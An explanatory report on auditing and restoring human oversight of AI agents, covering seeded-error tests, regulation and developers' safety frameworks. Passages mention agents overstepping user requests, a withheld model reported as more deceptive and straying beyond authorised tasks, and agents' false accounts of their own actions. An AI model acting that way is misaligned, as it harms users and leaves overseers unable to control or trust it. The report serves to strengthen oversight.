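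Confirming that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US organisation for auditors of listed companies. Auditors usually look for the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences. They also can't rely on managers' answers alone.

The invoice auditor should therefore ask the reviewer to explain, for some recent decisions including a few approvals, what they compared and what would have made them reject the invoice. The reviewer's manager should not be in the room, since they may be the source of the pressure to approve quickly. Researchers took a similar precaution for the Center for Audit Quality's *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020) when they interviewed external auditors without the audited company's management present. The employee who handles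 suppliers' complaints is also worth interviewing because they may know of errors that never reached the reviewer.

When AI output is used as evidence in financial reporting, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends keeping the prompt, configuration and model version, the reasons for choosing the sample, and a record of how each exception was resolved. JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to an international consultation, adds records of who authorised an important action and within what limits. The auditor should also keep the expert's judgements and the seeded errors so someone else can repeat the work.

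Raw logs alone are not enough, partly because they can be long. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces. They also warn against relying on an agent's own account of why it acted, which may be incomplete or false. For each payment in the sample, the company should be able to produce the invoice, the order, the approval and a record of the agent's actual steps.

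Finally, the findings have to reach someone who can act on them. COSO recommends reporting a weakness to the person responsible for the process and to at least one level of management above them, and reporting significant weaknesses to top management and the board. At the invoice company, the finance director could change the threshold, but only the board could accept a higher loss. A useful finding would include the estimated monthly loss, the likely cause, who has to respond and when the auditor will test again.

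Changes to the threshold need safeguards. In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence level for a match is high enough. Several people must approve any change to the required level, and a sample of entries is then checked. This prevents one manager under pressure from quietly loosening the rule, though it can delay an urgent tightening. To avoid that delay, a company could let one person tighten the threshold but require two to loosen it.

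### Who should do it

COSO ranks evaluators by how objective they are likely to be, from people who check their own work, to colleagues, to supervisors, to people with no stake in the control. But the team that runs the agent notices problems first and understands the work best. It can track volumes and approval rates every month, as long as nobody treats those figures as proof that review works.

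Internal auditors are better placed to measure the error rate and the catch rate because they don't depend on the agent's success and can usually report to the board. If they don't know enough about the work to recognise a subtle mistake, they need to borrow an expert from another department.

US bank regulators call the necessary combination "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as criticism by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about change. The guidance covers banks' statistical models and excludes generative AI and AI agents, but its test applies well to agents too. An outside consultant with the expertise and independence may still fail it for lack of influence, as may the manager who bought the agent, who can have plenty of influence but no independence.

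The same guidance normally limits internal audit to judging whether others have tested the models rigorously. A large company could do the same by having a separate risk team take the measurements and internal audit check that team's work. The invoice company is too small for that, but it could ask its external accountant to draw the sample, plant the errors and send the results to a board member.

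Outside auditors are most useful where the stakes are high or everyone inside the organisation has an interest in a good result. The agent's vendor may hold much of the evidence they need. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent. The vendor may have little reason to agree to either after an incident.

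### How often, and after which changes

An annual audit is easy to plan but can leave a problem undiscovered for most of a year. At the invoice company, the weaker reviewer adds 10,000 euros a month to wrong payments. If the decline happens suddenly at a random time, an annual audit will on average find it after six months, at a cost of 60,000 euros, and a quarterly audit after six weeks, at a cost of 15,000. The three extra audits are worth up to 15,000 euros each if such a decline happens every year, and 3,000 each if it happens every five years.

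The expert's sample alone costs 2,000 euros, so a full quarterly audit may only just pay for itself in the second case. It would also require rechecking two-thirds of the invoices the reviewer sees. The company could reasonably plant 20 errors every quarter and have the expert check 200 invoices once a year, or sooner if something changes.

Audits triggered by a change avoid waiting for a date. COSO's 2026 guidance advises updating risk records whenever models or configurations change, and the Federal Reserve's guidance likewise ties the frequency of testing partly to how often and how much a model changes. The auditor doesn't need to repeat everything each time:

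| Trigger | What to measure first |
|---|---|
| New model | Error rate, then the catch rate on the new model's own mistakes |
| New tools | Whether the threshold covers the new actions, then their error rate |
| Jump in volume | Total harm and each reviewer's workload, then the catch rate |
| Staff turnover | The new reviewer's catch rate |
| Incident | Error rate and catch rate for similar actions, including unreviewed ones |

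A company that relies only on triggers will miss fading attention, which happens without a triggering event. Incidents are also unreliable triggers because they depend on luck. COSO gives the example of a supervisor who sees that no customer has needed a refund for a billing error in a long time. The billing checks may be working, or they may have failed without yet causing a visible problem. Such indirect evidence is useful for a while after a direct test of the checks, but becomes less reliable as time passes.

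Triggers therefore work best alongside a fixed audit schedule. The company can count the time to the next scheduled audit from the date of a triggered one, provided the triggered audit tested the reviewer as well as the agent.

### Who checks the auditors?

Auditors can become careless for the same reasons as reviewers. Most of what they examine is fine, and nobody may notice what they miss.

This problem also occurs in financial auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, examining selected audits and the firm's own quality control (Center for Audit Quality, *Guide to PCAOB Inspections*, 2019). PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) describes auditors who had not sufficiently tested managers' reviews, or had too little evidence that results from earlier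 in the year still held at its end. The PCAOB (2013) then issued an alert about frequent failings in this area. In 2021, PCAOB staff were still finding some kinds of auditing deficiency that had recurred for many years.

These findings show that adding another layer of checking doesn't guarantee careful work in the layer below. They don't show that inspections are useless, since there might have been more deficiencies without them.

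Auditors don't need an endless chain of other auditors checking them, partly because an audit can reach the right diagnosis even if the auditor is mediocre. Suppose the auditor misses 40% of the wrong invoices. If the agent's true error rate is still 5%, the auditor will find about six errors in 200 invoices instead of ten. With the cut-off at four, the audit will still correctly conclude that the agent has not improved about 85% of the time. Measuring losses precisely would require a better auditor.

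Seeded errors also limit the problem of needing another expert to check the auditor, and then another to check that expert, because nobody has to trust an expert's opinion about the right answer. The company can add ten altered invoices to the auditor's sample and remove them from the results afterwards. If the auditor finds only four, the rest of the audit is suspect. Someone still has to prepare the altered invoices, but anyone can verify a changed digit by comparing the altered invoice with the original.

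Each further layer can also be much smaller. If an external accountant rechecks 20 of the auditor's 200 invoices, the extra cost is about 200 euros. COSO's *Guidance on Monitoring Internal Control Systems* lists quality reviews of the internal audit department among its monitoring procedures, and a company could arrange one every few years.

Actual losses provide a check on the audit that doesn't depend on anyone's diligence inside the company. Suppliers complain when they are not paid, and bank statements show where the money went. If the audit estimates wrong payments at 800 euros a month and suppliers report 5,000 euros' worth, the audit is wrong. If suppliers report less than the audit estimates, the audit may still be right, because a supplier who is paid twice may say nothing.

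## What do regulators, standards and AI developers' own policies require?

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight for some uses of AI, but it won't require companies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Singapore's IMDA framework for AI agents comes closer by recommending regular audits of human oversight, but it is voluntary. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has issued AI guidelines for financial firms and helped write SAFR, a white paper on safeguards for AI agents. Elsewhere, the main documents are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, US banking guidance on model risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

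| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | From when? | Must oversight keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Yes in principle, but with no set test |
| IMDA's framework | No | Any organisation that deploys agents | January 2026 | Yes, with regular audits |
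| MAS guidelines | Not legally, but supervisors expect firms to meet them | All financial institutions in Singapore | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | Yes, with regular reviews of controls |
| SAFR | No | Financial firms that choose to use it | July 2026 | It checks the agent's actions, not the reviewer |
| NIST's framework | No | Any organisation | January 2023 | Yes, with regular assessment of controls |
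| US model risk guidance | No | Banks | 2026 | It excludes AI agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through a contract or certification | Organisations that adopt it | December 2023 | Yes, through audits of the management system |

### Singapore

Singapore's government launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). In May, after comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA added indicators for auditing human oversight. One is the override rate, which is how often people reject or change the agent's actions. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve without looking. Shorter response times may mean that reviewers are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also suggests using data analytics to find "outlier" reviewers,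 whose decisions differ greatly from the norm.

All these indicators come from approval records, so they can mislead. A low override rate, for example, may only mean that the agent has improved. And if nine out of ten reviewers have stopped reading, a search for outliers would flag the one who still reads. But IMDA lists the indicators as only some of the ways to audit oversight, so a company could add seeded errors and still follow the framework.

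The framework also recommends choosing reviewers who know the subject and training them to recognise an agent's typical failures, such as relying on an outdated policy. If no reviewer is available, the system should block the action by default. IMDA's example division of responsibilities makes senior leaders responsible for the escalation process and product teams responsible for monitoring the agent. It doesn't make anyone responsible for auditing the reviewers, so a company that copied it unchanged might not audit them. PwC Singapore partly fills this gap for an agent that drafts internal reports by requiring a named owner of the use case to ensure appropriate human oversight.

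Singapore's financial firms will face more pressure to review their human oversight of AI. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines that cover every financial institution and all types of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite, and firms should regularly review their controls, including human oversight. If a firm can't reduce the risk of a vendor's AI to a level within that appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A draft of the guidelines also called for controls on retiring AI that exceeds the firm's risk tolerance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

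The first phase, from October 2027, covers governance and risk management systems. Human oversight belongs to the second phase, which begins a year later and includes what Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* calls life cycle controls. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) explains that basic policies are enough for low-stakes uses such as proofreading emails.

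The guidelines are not law. But Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* (2026), written about the draft, predicts that MAS will be more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections. A bank that never reviewed its approval step might therefore have to explain why. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, so it probably won't set more specific expectations for people who review agents soon.

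SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which MAS published in July 2026 with banks and financial technology companies, deals with agents directly. It describes software that checks each action an agent decides on before the action is carried out. Suppose a bank's agent proposes a payment. The software first verifies which agent is acting, then compares the payment with the bank's rules and the customer's instructions, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). It can then reject the payment, send it to a person, let it through, or let it through and flag it for monitoring. A tamper-evident log records each decision.

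Banks don't have to rebuild their agents to use SAFR; they can install a gateway that intercepts the agents' requests, according to Fintech News Singapore. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

Software like this could prevent some drift in thresholds, because it would keep the rules in one place and record which rule let each payment through. But if growing volume made a limit too loose, the software would keep applying it. None of SAFR's components tests whether the person who receives an escalated payment examines it.

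### The European Union

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The invoice company's agent is probably not high-risk, since paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses. The same agent would be high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants.

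The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding an approval step, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). Splitting a hiring decision among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either, because the guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined output shapes a decision about a person. The guidelines are not binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that authorities will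 use them as a benchmark.

The EU AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The design must let them understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on its output.

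Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Under *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates. They must also keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. Six months is too short to measure slow decay, because a company that kept only the minimum couldn't compare a reviewer's decisions with the same person's decisions a year earlier.

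A company may have both sets of duties even if it did not build the AI system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs.

An overseer who can't understand or stop the system would not satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A regulator could argue that a reviewer whose workload has tripled no longer has the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. But neither article requires the deployer to show that reviewers still catch errors. The Act's rule on automation bias concerns reviewers' awareness of it, and a reviewer who knows about the bias can still approve a wrong payment. The EU's rule on extra training for airport screeners does concern performance.

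Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for putting the duty on providers. They argue that this doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but the deployer largely controls the context, including how many cases a reviewer gets, how quickly the reviewer has to clear them and whether to hire a second reviewer.

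Enforcement will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether human oversight is effective. A checklist can show that a company has trained its reviewers and given them a stop button. An experiment could show whether reviewers use the button when they should, but it costs more, and its result may not hold after the system or the workload changes. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in automated decisions, but their rules are even less specific.

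European standards might eventually make the duty more precise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on several topics, including human oversight. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirement.

The standard on human oversight seems to be at an early stage. The Serbian standards institute listed it as a newly approved project in March 2026 (ISS, 2026). The companion standard on logging was further along, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May. The oversight standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore improve approval screens more than it improves checks on whether a deployer's employees still read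 them.

### The United States and international standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations define, assess and document how people oversee an AI system, and regularly assess whether existing controls are effective. Together, these recommendations cover the decay of human review, but NIST leaves the method and frequency to each organisation. In early 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its early work dealt mainly with security and how to identify agents and limit what they may do. This work can help a company enforce an approval threshold, but not check whether human review has weakened.

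The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk comes closer to an audit of human controls because it calls for effective challenge, but it doesn't cover AI agents. A US bank can borrow its methods, but the guidance doesn't set out how supervisors expect the bank to test people who approve an agent's payments.

An organisation can obtain a certificate for following ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer may demand that certificate in a contract. The organisation has to hold internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals and correct any problems it finds. Auditors from an outside certification body also return regularly, normally once a year.

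What the certificate shows about human review depends largely on what the organisation has promised. If the invoice company's procedures required its reviewer to catch 80% of seeded errors, an auditor could ask for the results. If they required only that an employee approve large invoices, the auditor might check only for a record of approvals.

Researchers and developers broadly agree that oversight of agents matters, but they agree less on how to do it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and caution that the evidence and practices behind them vary considerably in maturity.

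### How AI developers have changed their own thresholds

The companies that develop the most capable models also set thresholds, but for whole models instead of single actions. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company should have before it develops or releases a model with one of them. As with approval thresholds, the people who set these limits may come under pressure to loosen them, in this case because a competitor is about to release a better model.

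In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The second version, published in October 2024, raised the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic said that experience with the first version had shown the need for a more flexible approach. SaferAI, a research group that rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's score because it found the new thresholds and safeguards less precise.

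Anthropic then tightened the policy in one respect and loosened it in another. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. In May, it narrowed its next security level to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it had applied this level to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had published the change, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before having to meet it.

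The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead committed to publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* that he welcomed the greater openness but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

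Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company might change little if the others carried on. But the argument is about what a pause would achieve, not whether the risk that once justified one has become smaller. In the terms used for the invoice company, Anthropic raised its tolerance in response to its competitors, although it did so openly.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also become looser in some respects and broader in others. The first version, in December 2023, tracked the risk that a model could be used to persuade people on a large scale. The second, in April 2025, dropped that risk, which OpenAI said it would handle in other ways, including restrictions on political campaigning. The second version also added research topics, such as models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

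The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make a quiet adjustment harder, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them, and it has a stake in that decision.

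Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found another change in the 2025 version. The company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes. Readers could find it only by comparing the two documents, so anyone who relied on the list could miss this published change as easily as they could miss drift.

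Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, criticised the first version, from May 2024, as weak because it contained few firm commitments. The second version, from February 2025, recommended security levels for dangerous models and addressed the risk that a model might deceive its overseers. In it, Google also warned that whether it adopts these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, since safeguards at one company protect the public less if others have none.

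In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked risks five months earlier. The two categories are not identical, but the companies disagreed about which risks of this kind needed a threshold.

### A standard that held back a release

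In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, the company said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

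The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standard had some force, because enforcing it delayed a product. It also counts against the view that commercial pressure always weakens such standards. But one rejection is little evidence of how often a reviewer catches problems. To judge whether the standard has become stricter or looser over time, outsiders would need the test results and pass marks for each model OpenAI released.

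### How a published revision differs from drift

When a company publishes a revision, others can object to the decision behind it. Greenblatt could criticise Anthropic's security change because both the old and the new text were available. Drift leaves nothing comparable to examine, so the board never gets a chance to refuse it.

Some rules now require AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Developers of the most powerful models can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must record how and why they change their frameworks, and assess at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate and whether they are following it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is binding and requires large developers to publish any material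 change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification.

The EU code also requires companies to name who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee how the company manages risk, an executive might own a particular risk, a risk officer might monitor it, and internal auditors might check their work. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Dividing the responsibilities makes it harder for one executive to loosen the threshold in order to release a model.

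Publishing a standard doesn't prevent it from eroding in small steps, just as formal records didn't prevent this at NASA. A developer could publish five modest revisions that together allow a risk it would have rejected at the start. To notice this, a critic has to compare the latest version with the first one as well as the previous one.

A threshold can also drift while its wording stays the same. Many of the developers' thresholds depend on judgement, such as whether a model gives "substantial" help to someone building a weapon. If evaluators gradually expect more help before they call it substantial, the company has loosened its standard without revising its policy, and the EU code's change log and California's 30-day rule might not reveal it. Evaluators could test for this by rating an earlier model's results again without seeing the original verdict.

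## What restores oversight once it has decayed?

The right repair depends on what went wrong. Training won't help a reviewer whose workload has tripled, and a second reviewer can't stop wrong payments that never reach the queue. An organisation that has measured both its agent and its reviewer can start with the remedy that fits:

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Trials with people who review AI agents |
|---|---|---|
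| The threshold is out of date | Reset the limit and delete old exceptions | None, but the effect on losses can be calculated |
| The reviewer gets too many requests | Escalate fewer, better-chosen actions, or review plans and batches | Some, with mixed results |
| The screen hides what matters | Show the exact action, the original instructions and the relevant history | Two, with mixed results |
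| The reviewer defers to the agent | Record a judgement before seeing the agent's | None, but tested with AI advice |
| The reviewer is tired | Breaks and rotation | None |
| The reviewer has lost skill | Regular unaided practice, and feedback on missed errors | None for practice, one small study for feedback |
| The reviewer has reasons not to reject | Separate review from those who gain by approval | None |
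| Review never caught much | An automated check | Yes, by a vendor |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists most of these remedies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi based the list on research on automation and human attention, and did not test the remedies themselves. They recommend using several together. Some, such as breaks and seeded errors, don't depend on tired reviewers noticing their own decline.

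An outdated threshold is the easiest problem to fix, because someone can recalculate the expected loss and change a setting. The other remedies have to improve how people review, and their effects are harder to predict.

### Fewer requests

Sending an overloaded reviewer fewer requests seems an obvious remedy, because escalating every action can exhaust the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

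The most direct trial gives this idea little support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For the second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

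| Who decided | Requests per person | Oversteps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Participant, after a model filtered out harmless actions | 10 | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules, with requests where a rule said "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The filter almost halved the number of requests and raised the share that were oversteps from 39% to 70%, but participants did not block more oversteps. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so there was little fatigue for the filter to prevent. Fewer requests might help more over a full working day.

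The participants' own rules did worst because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to the participants later. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group. They still felt as much in control as the other groups did. Some of the group had joined after random assignment ended, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

Results from hospitals are more encouraging. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes software that alerted pharmacists to possible prescribing problems. After the hospital added information about doses, the share of alerts that led a pharmacist to intervene rose from 28.5% to 32.0%. The share of pharmacists' interventions that doctors accepted also rose, from 61.5% to 72.2%.

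In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, an intensive care unit introduced software that helped staff set suitable alarm limits. The share of nurses who reported that nobody had answered an alarm when a patient needed urgent attention fell from 43.9% to 25.0%. The typical nurse still reported spending 20 minutes per patient per shift on unnecessary alarms.

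Both hospital studies compared results before and after a change, so something else may have caused the improvement. But the staff had much longer than 11 minutes to learn that the alerts had become more useful. A company that improves its escalation rules should probably tell reviewers what has changed and wait a few months before judging the effect.

### What the reviewer sees

Some reviewers approve a harmful action because the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

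Better approval screens can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals, but the agent proposed sending a file built from the raw invoices. A conventional request did not reveal this. Other versions added the exact details of the action, then the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fullest version contained the same facts as the log, but connected them in a short statement of what the action would do.

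| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| With instructions and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% to 76% between the first and last versions, while the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. Sensitivity (d′) improved from about 1.3 to 1.8, so participants had not simply become stricter. Most of the gain came from adding information, and the further gain from organising it could have been due to chance.

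A redesigned screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's work on 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was small, but its results are a good reason to test a new screen with seeded errors instead of asking reviewers whether they like it.

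### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

People who see an answer first tend to be drawn towards it. The invoice company could counter this by hiding the agent's proposal until the reviewer has read the order and the delivery note and entered the amount and account they expect to pay. Any mismatch between the reviewer's entry and the proposal would then be hard to overlook.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested measures of this kind with people who received AI advice. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did, but they mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants liked the most effective versions least, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024).

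No trial has shown that this works for approving an agent's actions, though the task is similar enough that it plausibly would. It takes more time and staff may resent it, so the company might use it only for its largest payments and a random sample of the rest.

### Plans and batches

A reviewer can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, and suggests that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but the contrast could arise even if they paid the same attention to both, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, independently of each other, and rejects any plan that contains at least one such step. The chance of rejecting a plan with n steps is then:

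1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 steps, this is already 39%.

A rejected plan may not have been dangerous. The user may simply have preferred a different approach, and rejecting a plan wastes little effort because the agent hasn't started work. The figures are still evidence against the idea that users approve everything out of habit. To find out whether users pay more attention to plans than to single requests, researchers could plant the same error in both and compare how many users notice it in each.

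*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. The invoice agent's plan to pay every approved supplier could pass a careful review, and the agent could still use the wrong account number. Several of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.

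*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Participants who took part in planning and execution helped fix poor plans and errors. But some trusted a wrong result because the plan seemed plausible, and in some tasks participants made the plan worse.

Checks partway through a task avoid some of these problems. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to ask for confirmation by weighing the time each check takes against the work a user would have to redo if an error went unnoticed. In a trial with 48 people, this reduced the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred it. The time saved doesn't show that people would miss fewer errors.

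Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing it as a batch. The invoice reviewer could look at all of a supplier's invoices for the week side by side, which would make duplicates easier to spot. This is only a proposal, and it suits actions that can wait or that someone can undo, but not actions like deleting a database.

### Tired, unpractised or conflicted reviewers

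Breaks, shifts and task rotation are also only proposals for agent review. Vigilance research suggests that rest may restore attention. However, even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so breaks alone probably won't make poor review good.

Rotation can include doing the agent's work by hand. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had participants take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, these participants noticed more of its failures than people whose automation had stayed on throughout. The experiment studied attention and was too short to show whether practice preserves skill over years, but it supports having the invoice reviewer process some invoices without the agent every week. This would cost little and would keep at least one person in the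 company familiar with the work.

Feedback on missed errors is slightly better supported. Participants in Dissanayake's coding study did better after seeing their first results, but by then they had also had more practice. A company that already uses seeded errors can give reviewers this feedback at almost no extra cost.

Reviews should go to someone who does not benefit from approval. The company could send a purchasing manager's invoices to someone in finance, or have a colleague check the code that a developer's agent wrote. Managers could also stop rewarding the number of approvals and protect reviewers who delay a payment for a good reason. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend separating roles and changing incentives, but they cite no trial that measured the effect on missed errors. However, an independent reviewer may know less about the work.

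After any of these changes, the company should repeat the seeded-error test with errors the reviewer hasn't seen. An improvement may not be due to the remedy, because companies tend to act after an unusually bad result, and the next result is likely to be better anyway. If there are enough reviewers, the company can introduce the remedy for a random half of them first and compare the two groups.

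### Replacing routine approval with an automated check

If reviewers never caught many errors, restoring their original standard achieves little. It may be better to hand routine approvals to software and save people's time for the decisions where they make a difference.

Claude Code's automated check is the best-documented example. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that a language model reads the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a confident but wrong justification can't sway it. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

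In Anthropic's experiment, the check stopped 89.0% of dangerous commands, and adding the human testers' decisions would have raised that to only 89.6%.

The automated check also did better than manual approval in data from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least the equivalent of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

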